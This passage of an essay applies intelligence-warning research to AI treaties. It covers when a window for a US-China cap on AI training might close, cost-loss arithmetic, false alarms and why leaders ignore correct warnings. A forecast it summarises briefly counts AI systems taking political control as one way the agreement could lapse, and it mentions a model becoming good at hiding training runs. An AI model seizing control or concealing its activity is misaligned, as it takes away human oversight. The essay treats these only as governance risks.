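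Blame also pushes analysts to focus on threats rather than opportunities. The major warning failures Davis lists, including Pearl Harbor, Korea, Czechoslovakia, the Iranian revolution and Kuwait, were all attacks or upheavals that everyone could see. Many such surprises led to investigations, and the agencies changed their methods as a result. Davis adds that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a record of successful warnings. Grabo observes that a disaster averted by a good warning attracts no attention because it is a non-event. A treaty that nobody proposed is also a non-event, so Congress is unlikely to hold hearings about it.

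There is a reasonable argument for intelligence agencies to put threats ahead of opportunities. Leaders' attention is limited, and a government that misses an attack may lose a war, while one that misses a treaty usually ends up no worse off than before. The argument is less convincing when a treaty is meant to prevent a catastrophe. Marchio quotes Kenneth Knight, a former national intelligence officer for warning, who describes missing a strategic opportunity, like missing a threat, as a failure with "significant, if not existential consequences".

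### When pointing out an opening becomes advocacy

Calling something an opportunity seems to assume that the government should want it. An analyst who tells the president that a cap on AI training is now within reach appears to be recommending the cap, even without saying "should". The analyst may also have written about that opening and ignored another, such as a chance to get further ahead of a rival. If officials take the advice, the analyst has a personal interest in reporting that the policy is working.

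Analysts raised a similar worry in the workshops of 1993 and 1994, saying that such close support for officials would encourage politicisation. Davis answered by defining politicisation narrowly, as abandoning objective standards to support a world view or a policy preference. Helping officials to carry out their policies doesn't meet this definition, since that is what the government employs analysts for. Davis added that officials have reasons to want the truth, and quoted one who compared policymakers to surgeons, who don't last long if they ignore what they find when they operate.

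Defenders of opportunity analysis offer several safeguards. Analysts only identify and evaluate opportunities, and linchpin analysis requires them to show their evidence and assumptions, so that a sceptical official can find the weak point. In 1996 a Council on Foreign Relations panel recommended that separate teams analyse controversial subjects and that intelligence chiefs defend their analysts' independence. Paul Wolfowitz, a former senior Pentagon official, wanted analysts to set out several possible outcomes, so that competing officials could use intelligence to debate a policy and no faction could use it as a weapon.

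These measures make it harder to distort the evidence, but they do less to prevent a poor choice of subject. Two teams could agree that a cap on AI training is achievable without anyone asking whether another opportunity deserved the attention instead. The government could commission papers in pairs, one on the chance of an agreement and one on what it could gain by waiting or refusing, so that officials would have to compare them. This would be only a partial remedy, because analysts would still decide what went into each paper.

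Supporters of closer ties often cite the reviews of 1996, which found that irrelevance was a greater danger than politicisation. These reviews were less independent than they look, so their agreement is mostly evidence of what a circle of experienced people believed. Two former intelligence chiefs, Richard Kerr and Morton Abramowitz, served on two of the panels. Davis belonged to a third group and was also the witness whom a congressional commission quoted as saying that an analyst in no danger of politicisation is probably not doing the job.

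Later experience is less reassuring. By 2014 the CIA's guide listed the charge that the agencies had grown too close to policymakers, with the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons as a leading example. Davis had acknowledged earlier cases, over Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s. Davis's *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* places the dispute over Iraq's links with al-Qaeda in the same long pattern.

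The Iraq estimate was about a threat, which weakens the case for treating opportunity analysis as uniquely dangerous. An analyst who reports that an enemy is building missiles strengthens the argument for missile defences, yet few people call that advocacy, because almost everyone in a government wants to avoid an attack. Officials may disagree bitterly about whether they want a treaty. Opportunity analysis is therefore safest when leaders have already adopted the goal, as Kissinger had in the Lebanese case, and most open to the charge of advocacy when it describes an agreement that nobody in power has asked for.

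Gentry and Gordon offer a way to handle that situation. Their definition of strategic warning, which Gilmour quotes, includes recommending that leaders consider making a decision or taking action, but does not specify the action. An analyst who sees an opening could likewise tell leaders that they have a choice to make and leave the choice to them.

Davis advises analysts to answer officials who demand a flat prediction with an "if, then" statement that makes the conditions plain. The same form is useful in opportunity analysis. In 1968 an analyst could have written that if the United States ever wanted to ban multiple warheads without inspectors, it would have to do so before either side finished testing. Someone who hoped to build the warheads could have accepted that statement. An official opposed to limits on AI should likewise be able to accept a statement that begins "if the government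 ever wants a cap on training", provided the analyst would have written the same thing for an official who favoured one.

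## When a warning is worth giving

A warning that applies only if the government ever wants a cap on training still needs a date. Officials will ask where the date came from and what happens if it is wrong, because preparing an agreement takes money and attention they could use elsewhere.

### From a named agreement to a start date

The analyst begins by naming the agreement and its terms, since a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP have different windows. Each of the three conditions for a window then needs an indicator, something observable that would change early if the condition were failing. A good indicator is precise enough that two people who disagree about the treaty would agree on whether it had changed, so "growing concern about AI" is too vague. The table lists some possible indicators for a cap on training between the United States and China.

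| Condition | What to watch | Closing sooner | Closing later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties can check it | Compute needed to match a fixed set of 2026 test results | Falls more than threefold in a year | Falls less than twofold in a year |
| The parties can check it | Largest model trained across distant sites | A leading company trains its best model this way | Attempts stay far behind single-site runs |
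| The parties could accept it | Each government's position on foreign inspectors | A government bans them by law | A government admits them to a trial site |
| It would come in time | Share of AI research that AI systems do unaided | Companies report that it doubled in a year | It stays level for a year |

The analyst then estimates when each condition might fail, as a range of dates, because a single date can shift a lot when an assumption changes. In Gan's model, halving the price of monitoring moved the date by more than a year. The window closes as soon as one condition fails, so the overall risk is usually higher than the risk of any one condition failing. If each of the three conditions has a 10 per cent chance of failing within a year, the chance that at least one fails is 27 per cent if they are independent and 10 per cent if they always fail together.

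Finally, the analyst estimates the lead time and subtracts it from the expected closing date to get the latest start date. If an agreement will probably become impossible in January 2031 and takes three years to prepare, its latest start date is January 2028.

### Lead time in a draft law

Preparation can take a long time even after politicians have decided to act. On November 19, 2026, for example, two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said they were still asking experts to comment on the text.

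Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could order a company to halt in an emergency almost as soon as the bill passed, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this delay the bill's biggest problem. The sponsors may have allowed it because the government would first have to hire evaluators and write testing standards, while an order to halt mainly requires someone with the authority to issue it.

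If Congress had passed the act on December 4, 2026, the day that article appeared, most of it would have taken effect in June 2028. By then, the compute needed to match a given model would have fallen about fivefold, at the threefold annual rate that MIRI's researchers cite.

A treaty that relied on these evaluators to test American models would have to wait for them too. The treaty's lead time is the longest series of steps that must happen one after another. Suppose Congress took a year to pass the law. The evaluators would start work after 30 months, and two years of negotiation during that period would not lengthen the lead time. But if Beijing refused to sign until it had watched the evaluators work for six months, the lead time would be three years.

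### An invented case

These figures are invented to show how the estimates combine. A government is considering a cap on AI training. The cap needs monitoring equipment, which takes 12 months to build. Analysts estimate a 20 per cent chance that the window will have closed by month 12 and a 50 per cent chance by month 18. Building the equipment costs 1 unit, and an agreement that the parties would sign is worth 20 units. If the equipment is ready in time, there is a 25 per cent chance that they will sign.

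If the government starts six months from now, the equipment will be ready in month 18 instead of month 12. The chance that the window closes between those dates is 30 per cent, so the expected cost of waiting is

0.3 × 0.25 × 20 = 1.5

If the government waits, it might learn that the parties will never sign and so avoid building the equipment, but that saves at most 1, so it should start now. With a lower chance of signature, q, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.3 × q × 20, or 6q. That equals 1 when q is one in six, so under this rule the government should start now if it thinks signature is more likely than that.

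The rule slightly favours waiting, because it assumes that waiting always saves the full cost of the equipment. The table compares the options more exactly, using the value of the agreement minus the cost of building.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0.8 × 0.25 × 20 − 1 | 3.0 |
| Wait six months and learn for certain whether the parties would sign | 0.25 × (0.5 × 20 − 1) | 2.25 |
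| Wait six months and learn nothing | 0.5 × 0.25 × 20 − 1 | 1.5 |
| Never build | | 0 |

Even if waiting six months would show for certain whether the agreement would be signed, the government would do better to start now if q was above one in seven. If q was between one in sixteen and one in seven, the equipment would be worth building, but it would be better to wait for the answer first. If waiting would teach the government nothing, it should either start now or not build at all.

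The window has an even chance of closing by month 18, so the latest start date is month 6. A government that waited until then would have only a 50 per cent chance of having the equipment ready before the window closes. Analysts should therefore report the odds for each start date and allow for delays in building the equipment. If it is equally likely to take 12 or 18 months, the chance of having it ready in time falls from 80 to 65 per cent, even with an immediate start.

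The result depends most on the figure of 20, which is a political judgement. If the figure were 10, starting now would be as good as waiting until the answer is certain. An official who thinks the cap would do more harm than good would put the figure below zero and build nothing.

### How often a warning would be right

Most proposed agreements are not about to become impossible, which limits how reliable any warning can be. Suppose one in ten will be lost within 18 months unless somebody starts preparing, and analysts warn about 80 per cent of these but mistakenly warn about 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 proposals, they would correctly warn about 8 and mistakenly warn about 18, so fewer than a third of their warnings would be correct.

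| | Window closes | Window stays open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts warn | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Analysts do not warn | 2 | 72 | 74 |

Only 8 of the 26 warnings, about 31 per cent, are correct, although the analysts judge 80 per cent of both closing and non-closing windows correctly. If they caught every closing window, the share of correct warnings would rise only to 36 per cent. Halving their false warnings instead would raise it to 47 per cent.

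Weather forecasters have worked out when a warning this unreliable is still worth acting on. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe someone who will lose L if bad weather comes but can avoid the loss by spending C beforehand. Without protection, the expected loss is the probability of bad weather, p, multiplied by L, so acting is worthwhile whenever p is greater than C ÷ L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, any chance of bad weather above 10 per cent is enough.

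In the invented case, an agreement worth 20 with a 25 per cent chance of signature is worth 5 on average, and preparing for it costs 1. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when the chance that the window is closing is above 20 per cent. That chance is 10 per cent before any warning and 31 per cent after one. Assuming that preparation always comes in time, a government that prepared only when warned would lose 36 units over the 100 proposals, 26 from preparing and 10 from the two closing windows it was not warned about. It would lose 50 if it never prepared and 100 if it always did.

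Palmer and Richardson rate forecasts on a scale where 0 is the value of knowing only the base rate and 1 is the value of perfect foresight. A government with perfect foresight would spend 10, saving 40. The warnings in this example save 14, so they score 14 ÷ 40, or 0.35. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, warnings are most valuable to a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. The base rate here is 10 per cent, and the same warnings would score 0.6 for a user with that ratio. An official whose ratio is above 31 per cent should ignore the warnings, and one whose ratio is below about 3 per cent should prepare for every agreement, with or without a warning.

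Analysts rarely know what an official thinks a treaty is worth, so they can't know which side of the threshold the official is on. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, point out that a forecaster who announces that an event will happen makes a hidden assumption about the user's costs and losses. Giving a probability instead leaves that judgement to the user, which fits the rule that intelligence analysts leave the choice of policy to officials.

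### Crying wolf

The cost-loss rule assumes that people keep responding no matter how many warnings prove wrong. Roulston and Smith test the rule on Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, responding costs $60 and saves $600 if there is a wolf. Under the rule, the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance of a wolf, and up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false, but in the fable the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

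Roulston and Smith then let people's response depend on how readily the forecaster warns. In their simplest version, every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, acting costs almost nothing, and the forecaster warns whenever the probability is above w. If everyone obeyed, the warnings would prevent a loss proportional to 1 − w², so the forecaster should set w as low as possible. If people take frequent warnings less seriously, so that only a share w of them obey, the loss prevented is proportional to w × (1 − w²), which is greatest when w is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58 per cent. Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60 per cent for its early warnings of severe weather.

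A forecaster who took the fable seriously would warn much less often than the costs and losses alone would justify. But the gain from holding back depends on the event. Roulston and Smith found that a higher warning threshold cut the average cost by less than 5 per cent where confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, as is probably true of extreme weather. Closing windows are also rare, so analysts have little to gain by withholding warnings to protect their reputation.

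Studies of real warnings have reached different conclusions about how much false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto report that three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. They surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and compared the answers with each county's record. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to take shelter. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their impressions of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rates.

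*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* reaches the opposite conclusion, using American casualty records for 1986 to 2004. Its statistical model shows substantially more casualties where a larger share of the warnings had been false. Casualties are better evidence than people's survey answers about their own behaviour, but counties differ in many ways, such as how solid the houses are, and the model may not account for all of them. Laboratory results on drivers are also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers ignore a collision warning and others in which compliance hardly changed.

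How forecasters phrase a warning may matter as much as how often they are wrong. The volcano study *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people lose trust fastest when they take an alert as a definite prediction and it fails. It recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings. Later reviewers judged the 1976 evacuation at La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified even though no eruption followed. The failures to warn before the disasters at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism.

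None of these studies concerns ministers, who may receive only a handful of warnings about treaties in their careers and may remember which agency was wrong. An analyst can reduce this danger by writing that a window has a "three in ten" chance of closing instead of calling it "closing". One window that stays open will then rarely discredit the analyst, but officials can judge such forecasts only by keeping a record of many of them.

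### The case for waiting, and against

In the invented case, waiting could save only the cost of the equipment, but in practice it might also keep the parties from signing the wrong agreement. A treaty signed in 2023 that counted only the compute in the main training run would have missed the main advantage of the reasoning models that appeared a year later. Drafters at the time also disagreed about what should happen above their thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for an international laboratory to build the largest models, and one by Tolga Bilge that would also ban any model above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP outright.

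Tests of dangerous abilities may improve too. The researcher Luca Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails such a test is probably safe, but that passing doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. A model that answers biology questions correctly may still be no help to an amateur trying to build a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Governments that waited for results like these would have better grounds for a treaty and fewer doubters to win over.

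That reasoning holds only if governments have to prove that a model is dangerous before restricting it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe. Under that rule, poor tests are a reason to restrict training now, because no developer could yet supply the proof. People who disagree about waiting often disagree about whether governments or developers should have the burden of proof.

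Early rules can also use up the political attention that better ones would need. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, warned that the bill could close a policy window that felt "wide open" and prevent stronger regulation. The window had not closed seven weeks later, when Hashim and colleagues counted three stronger bills in Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. None had passed, so the warning may still prove right.

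The case against waiting is that nobody learns much by letting time pass. Preparing an agreement mostly means running trials and building prototypes, and somebody has to do that work. Waiting for proof of harm also runs into Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology is often hard to control by the time its harms are clear. Governments can build monitoring equipment without committing to sign an agreement.

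The arguments for waiting therefore apply mainly to signing an agreement and fixing numbers in its text, and much less to building equipment. Scholefield and colleagues recommend combining measures that governments could use immediately with a structure that they could change later. President Biden's 2023 order similarly let officials revise its compute thresholds, and a California bill that the governor vetoed would have done the same. Revising thresholds is harder in a treaty, because a party that benefits from an outdated threshold can refuse to change it.

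### The forecasts of 2023

In 2023, two researchers tried to estimate whether there would be time for the United States and China to agree to ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI that people could not control. Under the agreement, inspectors would check data centres, and the parties would stop exporting AI chips to countries that had not joined.

The first forecaster thought such costly measures would become possible only after a "risk awareness moment", a point after which concern about extreme risks is high enough among the relevant people. The forecaster saw about a 90 per cent chance that the agreement would need such a moment among the policy elite of at least one of the two countries. If it came among both elites and both publics, and at least ten specialists worked mainly on the agreement, the forecaster put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40 per cent. This was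 the product of a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted and a 70 per cent chance that talks with China would follow.

The forecaster estimated how long the talks would take by averaging the negotiating times of past agreements, giving more weight to the types that seemed most similar.

| Type of agreement | Weight | Average negotiation (years) |
|---|---|---|
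| American-Soviet and American-Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on a category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. The forecaster shortened it to four, with a 90 per cent interval from two to eight, mainly because they expected frightened leaders to hurry. Without the inspection agreements, the average would be 3.3 years. The method is biased towards short times because it counts only negotiations that ended in a signature. The talks on a full nuclear test ban took nearly four decades to produce a signed treaty.

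The second forecaster, writing later the same year, accepted the four years and asked whether a risk awareness moment would come early enough. The forecaster estimated a 44 per cent chance that one was already under way among American policymakers, a slightly better than 50 per cent chance for China, and a 60 per cent chance of one by 2026. The agreement would stop being useful once AI no longer needed many chips, AI systems took political control, or the economy depended on AI too heavily to restrict it. The forecaster expected this economic dependence about two years before AI transformed the economy, which a review of forecasts put at 2045 in the middle case. The forecaster therefore estimated at least a 40 per cent chance that there would be enough time.

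By December 2026, the two countries had not begun negotiating a cap on training. This does not refute either forecast, since the 40 per cent for serious talks depended on conditions that may not have been met. Nobody can even say with confidence whether the risk awareness moment has happened. Members of Congress have drafted a bill that would let a federal agency limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, and Hashim and colleagues see a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. But the bill has one Republican sponsor, and President Trump's warning in Shenzhen suggests that the moment has not come. The definition requires only that extreme measures be "possible, though not inevitable", so two observers could apply it to the same month and reach opposite answers. A House vote for a law capping training would have been a better indicator.

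The four-year estimate is still useful as a lead time. If the moment came at the end of 2026, the middle estimate for a signature would be the end of 2030, and the second forecaster expected inspections to take another six to twelve months to set up. By then, if algorithms kept improving on trend, MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips would no longer be reliable. For a cap of that kind to be in place by the beginning of 2031, work on it had to start by around the middle of 2026. The lead time and the algorithm trend are both rough, and governments that had a text ready could negotiate much faster, as they did in Moscow in 1963.

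Very little is known about how accurate forecasters are on treaties. The first forecaster found no suitable figures on how often proposed agreements are concluded, and settled on the 60 and 70 per cent by weighing the arguments. Dated forecasts from the arms control cases, such as Clark Clifford's accurate guess about the delay to the missile talks, are too few to help.

Weather forecasters can measure their skill because they make forecasts every day and see the results within days. Palmer and Richardson could therefore report that the value of the European weather centre's main forecasts had doubled in 15 years. Treaties are too rare to measure skill this way. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten proposed treaties a 20 per cent chance, another gives each 5 per cent, and all ten fail. If the treaties' chances were independent, the probability of ten failures would be 11 per cent under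 the first forecast and 60 per cent under the second. That result favours the second forecaster, but it could take a generation to see ten treaties succeed or fail. Analysts could build a record sooner by forecasting smaller steps, such as whether a foreign inspector will enter an American or Chinese data centre before the end of 2027.

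## Why correct warnings are not acted on

Leaders may fail to act even when an analyst dates a closing window correctly and explains it clearly. George and Holl call this the warning-response gap and trace it to a clash between two reasonable ways of thinking. Analysts prefer to warn early because early action is usually cheaper and leaves more options. Leaders prefer to put off hard choices because the problem may go away or someone else may be in office by then.

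Early warnings are also the least certain, so leaders receive them when they have the best reasons to wait. In the earlier example of a cap that becomes impossible in January 2031, leaders have to start preparing in January 2028, when inspectors could still find every large training run and there would be no visible problem.

### Korea in June and October 1950

In George and Holl's account, three things affect whether people notice a signal: how strong it is, what they expect, and what they gain or lose by recognising it. All three worked against the Americans before North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950.

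The signals were weak partly because few people were collecting them. According to Station HYPO's *Start of Korean War* (2025), American codebreakers had never listened to North Korea in a sustained way. The CIA's *The Korean War Controversy* adds that the agency had only three operations officers in Korea. Still, Rose's *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (2001) lists reports from June 1950 of civilians leaving the border area and of tanks and infantry moving towards it. On June 20 the CIA told President Truman and his secretaries of state and defence that the North could invade at any time.

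The officials reading these reports believed that only Moscow could order an invasion, and that it would do so only to start a world war. They saw no preparations for such a war in Europe. A CIA paper of June 19 described North Korea as a Soviet satellite that "exercises no independent initiative", and the State Department and military intelligence agreed. In fact Kim Il-sung, the North's leader, had taken his own invasion plan to Stalin early that year, and Stalin had approved it.

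Recognising the danger would also have been difficult because it would have meant reopening two decisions. American troops had left Korea in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson had publicly drawn a defence line that left the country out.

The CIA maintains that it gave strategic warning. In February 1949 its analysts wrote that an American withdrawal "would probably in time be followed by an invasion". But the agency concedes in its own account that its later assessments were vague and that it never gave a date.

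Four months after the invasion, the Americans missed much stronger signals. Intercepted messages showed Chinese armies massing near the Korean border. Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that they would never let American forces reach their territory, and Foreign Minister Zhou Enlai said in public that China would not allow a neighbour to be invaded. Yet on October 12 the CIA judged that full-scale Chinese intervention was improbable that year unless Moscow wanted a global war, and within days Chinese armies were crossing into Korea.

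The signals were stronger in October, but the expectation was the same, and leaders had more to lose by giving it up because General MacArthur's forces were winning and would have had to halt. Two surprises in one war are too few to show which factor matters most, but they suggest that better indicators of a closing window won't help much if leaders have already decided what the indicators mean.

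### Failing to warn and failing to act

Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviews a book whose editors, from the Norwegian Intelligence School, distinguish two types of failure. In Type A, an intelligence service fails to detect or report a threat. In Type B, officials receive the warning but don't act on it. Korea was largely Type A, because the reports described an army able to attack but did not forecast an attack.

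The situation Davis describes before September 11, 2001 was much closer to Type B. Analysts had said clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, and senior officials believed them. But the officials were less committed to the warning than they would have been to their own conclusion. They did not want to pay for protective measures, inconvenience the public or quarrel with interest groups and other agencies. Some observers call this an "inconvenient warning".

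A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, sees the same pattern before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American intelligence publicly and correctly forecast the invasion, but governments imposed the toughest sanctions and sent most of the weapons only afterwards. The officer's explanation is that an official who acts on a false warning faces visible, personal consequences, while one who ignores a true warning shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors.

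In the invented case of the monitoring equipment, the government gains 3 units on average by starting at once. Suppose the responsible minister takes all the blame for the cost of 1, but would get only a tenth of the credit for a treaty signed years later, or 2 units instead of 20. The treaty has a 20 per cent chance of success (0.8 × 0.25), so the minister's own expected result is

0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6

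The minister waits, although the country would gain from starting.

Psychology may add to the problem. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, points out that people will often risk a large loss later to avoid a small, certain one now. In experiments, they typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. A minister who did the same but cared only about the country's result would still start, because starting would be worth 0.2 × 19 − 2 × 0.8 × 1, or 2.2. Doing nothing would look better only if the minister weighed losses nearly five times as heavily as gains. With these figures, the uneven sharing of blame and credit explains inaction better than loss aversion does.

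### Persuading the people who decide

Meyer, De Franco and Otto argue in *Warning about war* that warners share the blame when leaders fail to act. They studied how three governments and three international organisations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. In the last chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), they conclude that earlier researchers had counted too many warnings. Analysts seldom labelled their reports as warnings, and they often hedged the important point or buried it in routine news.

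Whether a warning persuades a government depends partly on how hard the case is to diagnose, which other problems compete for attention, how much the government has at stake, and what policy it already prefers. The warner's credibility and the support of a few respected outsiders also matter.

A warner can be credible without being neutral. In *Worse, Not Better?* (2011), Brante, De Franco and colleagues observe that close political advisers often have more influence than neutral analysts, because leaders know the advisers' politics and can allow for their bias. They also advise warners to stress the consequences the listener cares about most. A defence minister might be unmoved by the general risk of AI accidents but alarmed at losing the ability to count a rival's chips.

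Woocher suggests that analysts could also frame preventive action as an investment, stress the money already spent, or offer to bring a risk close to zero, since people value a cut from 15 to 10 per cent more than a cut from 45 to 40. These methods use one bias to cancel another, and Woocher admits that nobody has shown that they work outside the laboratory. An official who noticed the technique would have reason to distrust the analyst's next report, and no honest analyst could promise that a cap on AI training would bring the danger near zero.

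*How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) gives outside organisations the safer advice to concentrate on high-quality reporting if they can't credibly say what to do. But better persuasion would not have prevented the failure Davis describes, because those officials already believed the warning.

### Ignoring an opportunity

Governments rarely hold an inquiry when they miss a chance for a treaty, as they might when they fail to foresee an attack. Senator Brooke asked Nixon to suspend tests of multiple warheads in 1969, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1974, the year Nixon resigned over Watergate. Woocher notes that people remember events better than non-events and are more prone to hindsight about wars that started than about wars that leaders averted. Officials therefore get little feedback that might teach them to take the next opportunity seriously.

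Describing a closing window as a potential loss instead of an opportunity may not persuade a minister to act. People tend to be cautious about gains, so a minister may refuse to spend money on the chance of a treaty. But when the choice is between a certain cost now and an uncertain loss later, people prefer to risk the loss.

Brante and colleagues find that a warning is more likely to influence officials who see it as a chance to make changes they already want, which gives warnings of opportunity an advantage. Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar law within days of Ashton Carter's briefings, when two influential senators were looking for a way to secure Soviet weapons. Most research on the warning-response gap concerns wars and atrocities, so there are only a few cases for comparing warnings of opportunity with warnings of threat. Warnings of opportunity seem likely to do as well when leaders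 share the goal, and considerably worse when they don't.

### Four remedies

Governments can prepare a response in advance and tie it to a specific warning sign. For example, a government might decide now that if a leading company trains its best model across distant sites, the science ministry will release money for monitoring devices within 30 days. Monnier, Benett and colleagues likewise recommend clear thresholds for action and procedures shared across agencies in *Warning Without Response*.

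The best evidence in Proctor's review for preparing responses in advance comes from Norway. Early, general warnings about hostile business takeovers led the government to create legal powers, which it later used when a Russia-connected firm tried to buy a company in Bergen. This is only one case, and most others in the book support the political scientist Erik Dahl's view that officials act mainly on specific, tactical warnings. Norway could also act alone, whereas no prepared response can make a rival government sign a treaty. Preparing in advance works best for money, staff and laws that one government controls.

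Governments can also act in stages, spending little while confidence is low. In the invented case, the latest start date for the equipment is month 6. If design takes three of the 12 months of work and a quarter of the money, a government could do the design now and decide about the rest as late as month 9. It would risk 0.25 instead of 1 and gain three months to learn more.

Brante and colleagues say that governments rarely protect money for prevention from the demands of current crises. Before the Ukraine war, the Cipher Brief author's corporate team persuaded a company to move its staff out of danger, a modest step that the company could reverse, though the author is describing their own team's success. Officials may treat a small step like this as a substitute for a larger one.

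The same author recommends that leaders rehearse decisions, as emergency services do, and that one named official be responsible for turning warnings into action. In a rehearsal, a minister could discover that nobody present has the authority to spend the money. Getting the right people to attend is hard. Woocher quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who offered to help the CIA if one of its ten top people would attend a full-day workshop, and never heard back. Rehearsals also suit sudden crises better than windows that close slowly, where there is no obvious moment when leaders must choose and the organisers would have to invent a deadline.

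Davis preferred to involve officials in the analysis from the start. They would help choose the subjects and the indicators, so that a warning would contain some of their reasoning. The model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where officials and intelligence professionals write assessments together. Davis doubted that this would end inconvenient warnings and worried that officials might dominate the analysts.

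The worry was justified. In September 2002, four months before Davis's paper appeared, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that the committee had approved. Lord Butler's official review later criticised the dossier for not making clear how limited the intelligence was. Korea shows another weakness of the remedy. In June 1950 the CIA, the State Department and the armed forces all made the same mistaken assumption. Working together makes officials more willing to accept a warning but does not make the warning more accurate, so somebody outside the group still has to challenge it.

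Prepared responses and graded steps look the most promising, because they ask the least of leaders on the day the warning arrives.

### Who could issue the warning on AI

Five kinds of body could tell governments that an AI agreement is about to slip out of reach.

| Body | Mandate | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services | Foreign governments and threats | Secret information about rivals, little about companies at home | Part of the government they warn |
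| Government AI security institutes | Testing AI models and researching their risks | Some models before release, mostly by agreement with companies | Under ministers' control |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarising the scientific evidence | Mainly published research | Chair and writers control the text; governments comment on drafts |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Yearly assessments, excluding military AI | Mainly published research | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
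| Independent researchers | Whatever they and their funders choose | Public data and whatever companies agree to show them | Free of government, but not always of funders or strong views |

Intelligence services know the most about what a rival would accept, but they don't ordinarily follow the laboratories and politics of their own country.

The AI security institutes could monitor the laboratories. Britain set up the first in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Their staff can see new abilities before the public does, so they could report, for example, that a model had become good at hiding training runs. But their main job is to examine AI systems, and they have no specific duty to estimate how long a treaty will remain possible. Ministers can also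 change an institute's priorities, as both new names suggest.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about thirty countries nominate advisers. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps its credibility with officials who dislike treaties. Its main editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, and a window that closes over a few months could easily do so between yearly editions.

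The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. A warning from the panel might influence many governments, but perhaps not the US government. Brante and colleagues describe a related difficulty in the European Union, where governments prefer their own sources. Analysts there learn to wait for more certainty and to soften their messages until everyone can accept them.

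Independent researchers can publish quickly and say plainly that a date is near. They are also the easiest to dismiss, particularly if they have campaigned for the agreement. Meyer and Otto's advice suits them well. If a group measured every year how much compute it takes to match a fixed set of 2026 results, officials could rely on those measurements whatever the group thought of treaties.

None of the five has the job of estimating when an agreement will become impossible. A government could divide the work, with its AI institute measuring the technical trends and its intelligence analysts judging what rivals would accept. A named official would receive both assessments and have to reply by a fixed date. Persuading two rival governments at once would probably take scientists from both, as in Geneva in 1958, though the agreement reached there broke down the following January, when the Americans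 presented new data that the Soviets distrusted.

### Whether a warning could speed up the race

Telling each side that time is short may make both hurry to build AI rather than to sign an agreement. In the seven weeks before the nuclear test moratorium of October 1958, American scientists, who knew when they would have to stop, carried out 37 tests and safety experiments in Nevada.

The payoffs in Gan's model show when a government might react to a warning this way. Ignoring the price of monitoring and assuming that inspectors would catch any cheat in time, racing is worth 1.0. Holding back is worth 2.5 if the rival also holds back and 0.6 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

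2.5p + 0.6(1 − p) > 1.0

or when p is above about 21 per cent. A warning that lowered a government's estimate from 30 to 15 per cent would therefore tip it into racing, while one that raised the estimate from 15 to 30 would do the reverse. So the effect depends on whether leaders come away thinking that a deal is slipping away or that the other side is now ready to make one.

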